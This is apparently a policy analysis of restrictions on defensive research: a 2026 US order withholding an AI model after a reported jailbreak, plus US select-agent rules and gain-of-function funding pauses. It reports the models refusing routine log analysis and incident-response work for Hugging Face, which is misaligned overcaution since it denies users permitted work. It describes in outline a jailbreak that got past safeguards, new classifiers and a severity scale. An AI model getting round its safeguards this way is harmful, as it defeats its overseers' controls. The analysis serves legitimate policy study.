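Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that the safeguards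 had failed, although Anthropic is the one reporting it and the centre may have reached it only after the order.

Anthropic objected to this order but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the government follows a transparent process set out in law.

### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Kahn reported that about 100 people had signed by Monday. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatories that week, including at least 26 current or former heads of security. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while adversaries were advancing quickly, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

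They also argued that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, since GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do what had alarmed the government. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, objected that the letter's claims contradict each other, and he has a point. If other models were nearly as good, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could, and neither group lost much. If Fable was far better, the order took a valuable tool from attackers as well as defenders.

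The signatories could answer that Fable's extra quality helps defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to find every serious flaw in a system, while an attacker may need only one. That is plausible, but nobody tested it.

Mythos 5 is a better example for them. Attackers had no authorised access to it, so unless one had stolen or bought access, the order took the model only from defenders Anthropic had approved. But those defenders had used it for only three days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so they could presumably go back to the earlier Mythos Preview.

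The order lasted only 18 days, which also limits how much it could have favoured attackers. At Commey's illustrative rates, about 4.6% of sophisticated attackers and 3.4% of defenders would find a substitute for a withheld model in that time, so nearly everyone in both groups would go without. If adequate substitutes already existed, as the signatories believed, nearly everyone could have switched at once. Attackers gain little advantage in either case. The signatories couldn't have known that the order would end so soon, and their argument would have been stronger if the order had lasted a year.

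### A new classifier and a wider margin

To get the order lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but hasn't said how many more false positives it causes in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report and may not hold for new ones.

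Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. Anyone who repeats Amazon's experiment on Fable may therefore get much the same answer from Opus. The classifier adds protection only when Fable would find something that Opus would miss, and legitimate users also lose the most in those cases.

Anthropic calls Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak because it reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. The margin works like a strip of empty ground inside a fence. A user who gets over the fence lands on work that Anthropic would rather allow anyway, and he needs a better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to block:

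| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or modifying malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
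| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs or malware, responding to incidents | Allow, though the margin catches some |

By this list, the hospital analyst should get an explanation of her script. The man who bought the script should get one too, but any changes he asks for count as modifying malware. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but the classifiers don't reliably follow it. The list classes log analysis and incident response as benign, yet about two weeks after Fable returned, Anthropic's models refused much of that work for Hugging Face.

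Moussouris had predicted that blocking the technique would slow defenders down, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did, because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to block more legitimate work so that the government doesn't single them out. Another developer has shown some sign of caution. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June it limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

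Fable 5.1 eased the restrictions on 1 September, so users may have been subject to the stricter classifier for up to two months, more than three times as long as the order lasted.

### Five levels of severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

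Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

Assessors can raise the level set by the total but not lower it. If the first score is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

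By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models did everything Fable did. Officials who thought the technique removed the safeguards completely would have rated it much higher. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the officials would have seen where they disagreed, but they would still have needed to look at the same evidence to settle it.

The scale accounts for the objection to leaky restrictions by counting only what attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But this also means that when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models are scored as less severe. The companies named as drafters develop AI models or sell access to them, so they have a commercial interest in low scores, and someone outside the industry would need to check the scoring.

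### What the 18 days did to either side

Nobody appears to have measured the harm to defenders or the delay to attackers. Moussouris wrote that adversaries "kept right at it" with GPT-5.5 and other models, but she gave no figures. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that in a demonstration he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. This suggests that an attacker could have managed without Fable, but it doesn't show how many did.

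The government also hasn't identified an attack that the order prevented. The order probably didn't interrupt any attacks that Anthropic knew about, since the company's September threat report found no hacking with either model.

Some of the missing numbers should be recoverable. Anthropic knows which customers used Fable for security work before 12 June, and could count how many carried on with Opus 4.8 and how many left. It could do the same for accounts it later banned for hacking. Glasswing partners could compare how many flaws they fixed in the weeks with and without Mythos 5, although three days of use before the order is a poor baseline.

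## US select agent rules after 2001

The United States has regulated scientists' access to dangerous pathogens for more than two decades, long enough for researchers to compare papers, authors and spending before and after the main laws. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin whose possession and use the government regulates because someone could turn it into a weapon. The list includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the smallpox and Ebola viruses, and toxins such as ricin. Scientists have to work with these agents to develop vaccines and treatments against them, so the rules apply mainly to people preparing defenses against an attack.

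### From shipping rules to possession rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a laboratory supply company. He faxed a false letterhead that gave his home address as a laboratory. The company shipped the vials but became suspicious when he telephoned to ask where they were, and alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the unopened vials in his glove compartment. As Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security*, no law then stopped anyone from acquiring plague, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

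Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, anyone who shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC, but a laboratory that only stored anthrax it already had did not. In autumn 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the strain used in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had shipped or received agents since 1997.

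Two laws closed this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification such as genuine research. It also barred "restricted persons" from having select agents at all. These are fugitives; illegal drug users; people in the country unlawfully; people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison; anyone the authorities have ruled mentally unfit or committed to an institution; people with a dishonourable military discharge; and nationals of countries the US government considers supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

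The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 extended registration requirements, which had covered transfers of select agents, to their possession and use. Laboratories had to restrict access to people with a legitimate need, keep inventories, accept inspections and submit their staff for background checks. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the current procedure, in which each person fills in a form and provides two fingerprint cards for the FBI to review. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 registered facilities.

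### Destroyed collections and the Butler case

The government expected the new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Ten years later, far fewer than 1,500 facilities were registered. Some institutions may have given up their agents to avoid the expense, or the original estimate may have been too high.

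Some laboratories destroyed samples in response to the rules. Casadevall and Imperiale (2010), in *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List*, used a questionnaire to follow up rumours among microbiologists and confirmed at least 13 cases, which included losses of viruses, bacteria and fungi. Old samples can help researchers understand new strains, as influenza collections had with a recent pandemic strain, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Imperiale told the station that the survey couldn't show how common the destruction was and might have missed some of it.

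Morse doubts that the rules caused every loss. He points out that laboratories also lose collections when funding runs out, and that the government tried to find new owners for unwanted samples. He isn't neutral, since he worked for the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the 1996 system. But he is right that 13 cases mean little unless we know how many collections laboratories normally discard.

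The prosecution of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, alarmed microbiologists more than the fees did. In January 2003 he reported about 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. The FBI said it had accounted for all the vials and that the public was in no danger, but the authorities arrested Butler for allegedly giving agents false information (Los Angeles Times, *Professor Accused of Lying About Missing Vials of Plague*). The government charged him with 69 counts, including lying to investigators, moving plague without permits, tax fraud and diverting clinical trial payments from his university (Malakoff 2004, *Butler Gambles on Appeal*).

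The jury acquitted Butler of smuggling and of lying to the FBI, as Miller reported in *Butler verdict perplexes*, but convicted him of fraud and of improperly shipping plague samples to Tanzania, the country they came from. He served 19 months of a two-year sentence. Miller's *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case* reports that his last appeal failed in May 2006.

Butler's case is weak evidence about the burden of the 2001 and 2002 laws, because the fraud had nothing to do with plague and the jury rejected some of the most serious charges. It may still have changed how other scientists behaved. Seeing a colleague report missing samples and end up in prison gave them a reason to avoid plague research or keep quiet about inventory discrepancies. Students were also at risk. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student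 who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that threatened his hopes of a military career.

### More papers, at a higher cost each

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the main attempt to measure the laws' effect, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They analysed US research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent. If a change appeared in anthrax and Ebola research but not in *Klebsiella* research, general trends in microbiology probably didn't cause it.

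By most measures, select agent research grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers a year, more people wrote them, and new authors joined the field faster. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. The work didn't concentrate in a few institutions that could afford the security, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to.

After the rules took effect, American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have affected that kind of anthrax research least, so it's hard to attribute the decline to them.

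Dias and colleagues found two harmful changes in select agent research. Authors left the field faster than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella* research. The larger change was a drop in the number of papers published per million dollars of research funding. The table uses figures from Morse's summary of the study.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper after 2002, compared with before |
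|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But if Morse's figures for the control are right, research that the rules didn't cover also became more expensive. After dividing by the control's increase, anthrax papers are still about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola papers about 1.5 times. The laws may have caused some of these large increases.

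### The effect of the biodefence money

The government greatly increased funding for research on these pathogens at the same time as it restricted access to them, and a funding increase can by itself raise the cost per paper. For example, if a field's annual funding rose from $1 million to $10 million and its annual output rose from 17 papers to 30, the number of papers per $1 million would fall from 17 to 3. That is the same fall that Dias and colleagues found for anthrax, but in this example no rule has changed and scientists are publishing nearly twice as many papers.

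This could happen because new money pays for laboratories, equipment and training long before it leads to papers. When a field expands quickly, funders may also support weaker projects that they would once have rejected. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues didn't account for changes in the kind of research. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive, and laboratory animals had gone up in price. Universities were also asking scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants.

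Comparing the results with *Klebsiella* can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the biodefence money, because *Klebsiella* researchers weren't subject to the rules but presumably also missed most of the money. A better control would be a pathogen that attracted the new money but stayed off the select agent list.

The higher turnover of authors is weak evidence for the same reason. The rules may have driven people out, or the money may have attracted people who never meant to stay. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

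The study therefore doesn't show that the laws weakened American biodefence. Defenders produced more research after 2002 than before, because the government gave them much more money while making their work harder. The effect of the rules depends on how much more they would have produced with the same money and lighter rules. If the rules alone made each paper 1.5 times as expensive, the field would have produced a third fewer papers than its budget could otherwise have funded. The rules would not have reduced output at all if the new money explains the whole increase in cost per paper.

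### What scientists said about the rules

Dias and colleagues also interviewed researchers by telephone. Most thought collaboration had increased since 2002, but they said restrictions on moving organisms and entering laboratories made it slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about paperwork. In a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. About 40% said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds. These payments are a more direct sign of a burden than the cost per paper, because the money would otherwise have gone to experiments.

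But few researchers wanted to abolish the rules. Morse cites a survey by Victoria Sutton in which 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the system. Many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. In *Scared Straight*, Sutton (2016) asks whether handling deadly pathogens is scarier than filling in the paperwork. Surveys like these may overstate support because they miss the scientists who left the field, some of whom said publicly that they would rather give up select agents than comply.

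A committee of the National Research Council (2009), which advises the US government on science, reviewed the system in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*. It concluded that the research was essential to the national interest and that the rules should vary by laboratory and agent. Its chair, the microbiologist Rita Colwell, warned in the preface that some proposed security measures would only make research more difficult, so that "overall security will be diminished, not strengthened". This is the strongest form of the objection to leaky restrictions, but the committee had only three and a half months and offered it as a judgement. The committee also included select agent researchers, who had an interest in lighter rules.

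Nine years later, there were still no better figures. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) counts abandoned projects, lost training and the loss of an institution's ability to do select agent research among the indirect costs. It also lists the data that researchers would need to collect before estimating them. A study of published papers would miss grant applications that nobody wrote, because they leave no record.

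### An attacker with authorised access

The FBI concluded that a government scientist with authorised access to anthrax sent the 2001 letters, but he died before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested this conclusion. Morse writes only that the spores "presumably" came from a federal laboratory, and *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* calls the attack a suspected insider crime.

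If the FBI was right, the main rules of 2001 and 2002 were poorly suited to preventing the kind of attack that prompted them. A scientist employed to study anthrax works in a registered laboratory and has a legitimate need for the bacteria. The background check looks for indictments, convictions and other disqualifying facts, so someone with a clean record passes it, whatever he intends to do later. An inventory may not reveal the theft either, because he can take a trace too small to notice and grow more.

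The rules are better suited to stopping outsiders like Harris. He could no longer order plague legally without registering, and the police could arrest him for having it without a legitimate purpose. Casadevall and Relman (2010), in *Microbial threat lists*, accept that the list protects against smallpox, which no longer circulates, and against agents that are hard to find in nature. But many other listed agents live in American soil or animals, and an outsider with some microbiology training could isolate them. Casadevall and Relman conclude that if the list slows research while offering little protection, it could make the country more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics.

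Their argument is convincing for common agents, but it probably understates how much it helps to make an attacker start from nature. The attacker would have to find the organism, identify it correctly and keep it alive, and might end up with a less dangerous strain than a laboratory has. Each step takes time and adds another chance to fail or get caught. Harris had the training, but he still tried to buy plague bacteria rather than isolate them from nature.

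The available records can't show how often the rules prevented a theft. Laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none concerned a theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss, which occurred during one of 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the package. This is reassuring, but there may have been few attempted thefts for the rules to prevent. The figures also depend on scientists reporting their own problems, which Butler's case may have discouraged. An insider could also take a trace of bacteria without anyone noticing a loss to report.

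Other countries don't provide a useful comparison. Germany added no biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied on older safety rules, including a 1900 law that requires scientists who work with dangerous pathogens to have suitable education and a state licence. Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack. However, attacks are so rare everywhere that its experience is weak evidence about which system works better.

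### Changing the list

The anthrax investigation did lead to rules aimed at insiders. In October 2012 the government put the 13 agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, into a new group called Tier 1. People must now pass a suitability assessment before they start working with these agents, and their employers must keep assessing them afterwards. Laboratories must also control access outside working hours, put three physical barriers between an intruder and the agents, and train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

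These measures are a better response to the 2001 attack than another criminal record check, because a colleague may notice a change that no database contains. The measures could still miss a determined insider who behaves normally, and nobody appears to have measured how many insiders they catch.

The government also created tiers to answer scientists' complaints. Under the 2005 rules, a laboratory needed much the same security for a mild pathogen as for Ebola. In 2009 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, and the government did both. According to *Trimming tiers*, the list grew from 46 agents to 79 by 2008, partly because Congress had added animal and plant diseases, and fell to 66 after the reform.

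Most of the changes that Morse lists were extra requirements for Tier 1. Tiering therefore spared laboratories working on the remaining lower-risk agents from new rules, but it didn't lift many of the old ones.

When the government removes an agent from the list, all of these restrictions end. The law requires it to review the list at least every two years, and in December 2024 it removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency, had explained that modern farming made the five agents unlikely to spread, so they posed little risk to animals or the economy. When it announced the final decision, APHIS said that removing the barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics", which amounts to accepting that the rules had been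 holding back protective work.

The correction was slow. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) traces the decision through public notices in 2020 and 2024, and the removal took effect only in January 2025. The review also tightened controls on Nipah virus by raising it to Tier 1. After public comments, the government dropped a plan to take the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1. Scientists who want an agent removed from the list can therefore expect the government to consider their case, but they may wait years.

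The *Brucella* decision also makes a better study possible. The rules changed without the surge of money that confused the results after 2002, so researchers could compare spending and papers on *Brucella* before and after January 2025 with those on a similar bacterium that was never on the list. A reliable answer would require several years of papers, since a project that began when the rules ended may not have published yet. The comparison would also miss scientists who gave up on *Brucella* years ago and never came back. But if spending per paper fell sharply, that would be stronger evidence of what the rules cost than anything available from 2010.

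## Pauses on gain-of-function research funding

The select agent rules govern who may keep dangerous pathogens. The US government also tries to control what scientists do with them, mainly by refusing to fund certain experiments. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed experiments may make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, suspended more of it in 2025, and banned federal funding for a broad class of it in July 2026.

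Many of the affected scientists study how the next pandemic might start, so they count as defenders. But their critics worried about laboratory accidents at least as much as about terrorists. A pause could make people safer by preventing accidents, even if it never stopped an attacker.

### What the 2014 pause covered

The dispute intensified over two papers published in 2012. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in a series of safety breaches (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*).

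On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause on new funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause applied to projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. It didn't apply to testing naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to have either effect.

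In a set of answers that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped work under existing federal contracts but had only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It allowed computer modelling to continue, along with experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

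The White House asked scientists with other funding to join the pause voluntarily. Foundations and foreign governments could still pay for the same experiments. Nobody appears to have counted how many projects found other money or moved abroad.

Officials expected to have a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

### Twenty-one projects and ten exemptions

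The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. It wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to check whether their experiments met the definition. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Ten of those received exemptions. TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times, says five were on flu and five on MERS.

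Most of the exemptions came quickly. By 18 December 2014, NIH had exempted all five MERS projects and two of the flu projects, and said it hadn't yet refused any request (CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014)). The other three flu exemptions must have come later. So a third of the projects waited about two months, while eleven got no exemption in more than three years. Collins said in 2017 that those eleven were "probably obsolete", and that anyone who wanted to resume one would probably have to submit a new proposal.

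The MERS projects show why officials granted exemptions. Ordinary mice don't get MERS the way people do, so researchers were adapting the virus and the mice to each other to create a small animal for testing drugs and vaccines. The pause covered this work despite its purpose, because a virus that makes mice sicker is more harmful to a mammal.

Five days after the announcement, the NIH virologist Kanta Subbarao questioned at a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisory board whether it was wise to stop this work during an outbreak. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time for this type of pause to occur" because doctors had found a dozen more cases in recent weeks (KBIA, 2014). In December the MERS researchers argued their case at a second meeting and persuaded some sceptics. NIH told Frieman on 17 December, two months after the pause began,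 that his experiments could resume.

The exemption procedure therefore worked for the MERS mouse research, but the researchers had to spend part of an outbreak arguing for the exemption. The two-month delay was long for an epidemic, though short compared with the time it takes to develop a vaccine. No evidence has emerged that it changed the course of the MERS outbreak or held up a particular treatment.

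Flu surveillance should not have needed an exemption. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told the October meeting that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included monitoring the flu viruses then circulating (GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014)). The announcement had excluded naturally occurring viruses, and the answers published in November said that surveillance should continue unless it involved making a virus more dangerous. So the fault lay in how NIH applied the rule to her projects, not in the rule itself. It isn't clear how long her monitoring stopped or whether her group missed anything important.

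Kawaoka's group waited longest to take its next step. During the pause, it looked for changes that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells, without using live virus. Kawaoka told CIDRAP in December 2017 that his team would now propose testing how those changes affected the way the virus itself grew (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause had held back the most dangerous part of the research while letting him do a safer part first, which is close to what the pause's supporters wanted.

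### An accident doesn't need an attacker

A funding pause binds only the people who obey it. That matters a great deal if the danger is a terrorist, who doesn't apply to NIH for a grant. It matters much less if the danger is that a careful, well-meaning scientist infects herself with a virus she has made more contagious. The people who obey the pause are then the ones whose experiments might cause a pandemic, and stopping them removes that risk.

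The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. He thought scientists should keep preparing for pandemics but look for safer ways to assess the threat.

However, a laboratory that does an experiment in 2018 instead of 2015, with the same staff and equipment, runs the same risk of an accident. A pause reduces the total risk only if some experiments never happen, if scientists find a safer way to answer the question, or if laboratories become safer in the meantime. The first two probably happened to some extent. Eleven projects never got an exemption, and Kawaoka learned something from cells without using a live virus. But if a foreign laboratory did the missing experiments with weaker precautions, the pause may have moved the risk abroad or even increased it.

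Publication is a separate danger because a method for making a virus more contagious can help an attacker who could never have invented it, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in print. Delaying the experiments also delays the publication of their results, but it did nothing about the two papers from 2012, which anyone could already read. Michael Osterholm, who was on the advisory board during the dispute over those papers, thought scientists could do such experiments safely but worried about the work going ahead before the government settled who could read the details. He told CIDRAP that he wanted to know what would let Ebola spread through the air, but without giving the public "a blueprint on how to do it".

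### What the Gryphon assessment could measure

During the pause, NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016), a presentation by the study's leader, describes eight months of work in three parts: a quantitative estimate of the risk of laboratory accidents, an assessment of deliberate misuse that was partly quantitative and partly based on judgement, and an assessment of the benefits. The resulting report was about 1,000 pages long.

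Gryphon estimated how much riskier it is to work with a modified influenza virus or coronavirus than with the natural version, but it had too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely work with either version was to cause a pandemic.

That limitation matters because a comparison of risks can help a funding agency identify the most dangerous experiments, but not decide whether they are acceptable. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a modified strain is 20 times as likely as the natural one to escape and cause a pandemic. If a year's work with the natural strain has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a pandemic, the same work with the modified strain has a chance of one in 50 million, which many people would accept for a better vaccine. If the natural strain's chance is one in 10,000, the modified strain's is one in 500, which hardly anyone would accept.

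Outside experts had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that he had less than a month before the comment deadline, so he closely read only the chapter on accidents.

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis. According to Discover, it concluded that some projects might be clearly necessary and others clearly too dangerous, but that most would be hard to decide. In its final recommendations in 2016, the advisory board similarly proposed extra oversight for only a small subset of gain-of-function studies.

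### The 2017 framework

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing such projects individually. The framework applied to research expected to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that might spread widely among people. The funding agency reviewed a proposal's scientific merit, and then experts from across the department weighed its risks and benefits.

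A project had to meet eight criteria. Among other things, the reviewers had to find it scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, and the laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond quickly to an accident. The scientists also had to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well.

Lipsitch saw a loophole in that last test. A scientist could ask whether one particular strain of bird flu could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Only a dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty, so the project would pass. But every strain in nature is different, so the answer might be of little use against the strain that eventually causes an outbreak. To address his criticism, a reviewer would have to judge how useful the answer was as well as whether there was a safer way to get it, and the choice of question is harder to review than the choice of method.

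In 2017, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security approved of the review by department experts, but he would have preferred to see the framework working before NIH lifted the pause. He also objected that the framework exempted surveillance activities, because calling an experiment surveillance doesn't make a new strain less risky, and he feared that dangerous work would avoid review under that label. He said there were "serious debates" about whether some enhanced-pathogen projects helped surveillance in practice. Schultz-Cherry had the opposite complaint, that in 2014 NIH had stopped surveillance it should have left alone.

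Lifting the pause didn't automatically restart the paused projects. On the day NIH lifted it, officials hadn't decided what to do about a handful of the paused flu and MERS studies, according to Science's report, reproduced in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Government reviewers later cleared bird flu projects led by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The approvals became public in early 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

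### Testimony about the losses

Evidence of the pause's effect on science comes almost entirely from scientists' own accounts. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, said colleagues' work was in limbo and they spent a lot of time justifying it. He also said nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field. Subbarao, Frieman and Schultz-Cherry spoke in the first days of the pause, when they could only predict its effect on their work.

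Nobody appears to have measured the pause's effect on papers, careers or vaccines. Dias and colleagues studied thousands of authors when they examined the select agent laws, but the pause affected only 21 projects, and even a large effect on so few would be hard to tell from chance. Comparing the ten exempted projects with the other eleven wouldn't help much, because officials exempted the ones they thought most urgent.

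The small number of projects also limits how much harm the pause could have done. The harm might still have been serious if one of the eleven projects would have led to an important vaccine, or if young virologists avoided the field for fear of another pause. No study has established either. It is just as hard to know whether the pause prevented an accident, because experiments that were never done leave no record of what would have gone wrong.

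### The 2025 order and 40 suspended projects

In May 2025 President Trump ordered research agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The covid pandemic had made the dispute over such research much more bitter, because some people suspected that scientists had altered the virus, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals as its source.

NIH acted on the order in June. According to University of Maine's *Research Compliance* (2025), its definition covered any work that could cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or helping it spread. This applied to any pathogen, whereas the 2014 pause applied to three named diseases. Grant holders had until the end of the month to say whether their projects complied (Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*).

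*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects stopped as a result, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen also stopped.

Scientists objected that tuberculosis is an odd target for a rule about pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The strongest answer is that an escaped strain might resist the usual drugs. That would justify looking closely at experiments that create drug resistance, but not suspending research merely because it involves tuberculosis. Without a public account of why officials stopped each project, it is impossible to say how many of the 20 or so were mistakes.

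### The July 2026 ban

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published on 28 July, replaced the earlier review policies, including the 2017 guidance. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if they "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.

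If an experiment only might have one of these effects, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The two categories are hard to tell apart because "substantial risk" and "could potentially result" both require guessing the outcome of an experiment nobody has done.

| | October 2014 pause | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS | Any biological agent that can cause harm |
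| Federal funding | No new money until the government adopted a policy | Permanent ban, with outside review of uncertain cases |
| Urgent work | Agency head could exempt a project | Faster review of uncertain cases, but no exemption from the ban |
| Other funding | Voluntary pause | Not banned, but institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report it |

The change in exemptions could have determined whether the MERS mouse research got funded. Adapting a virus to mice changes its hosts, which is one of the seven outcomes. In 2014 Frieman could admit that his experiments fell under the pause and argue that they were urgent. A scientist in his position now has to show that the work falls outside the definition. She would have a reasonable case, since the policy says that it doesn't prohibit developing medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh their benefits. But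 if the reviewers disagreed, she couldn't get federal money by arguing that an outbreak made the work urgent.

The penalties also encourage scientists to be overcautious. The lead scientist on each proposal must state in writing whether the research might count as dangerous, and an institution or scientist who fails to recognise and report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Someone who flags a harmless project faces paperwork and a review that should take no more than 90 days. A prudent scientist will therefore flag too much or choose a different subject. This could plausibly cause the chilling effect that the Johns Hopkins immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears. She goes further and argues that the policy is intended to chill all research on infectious disease.

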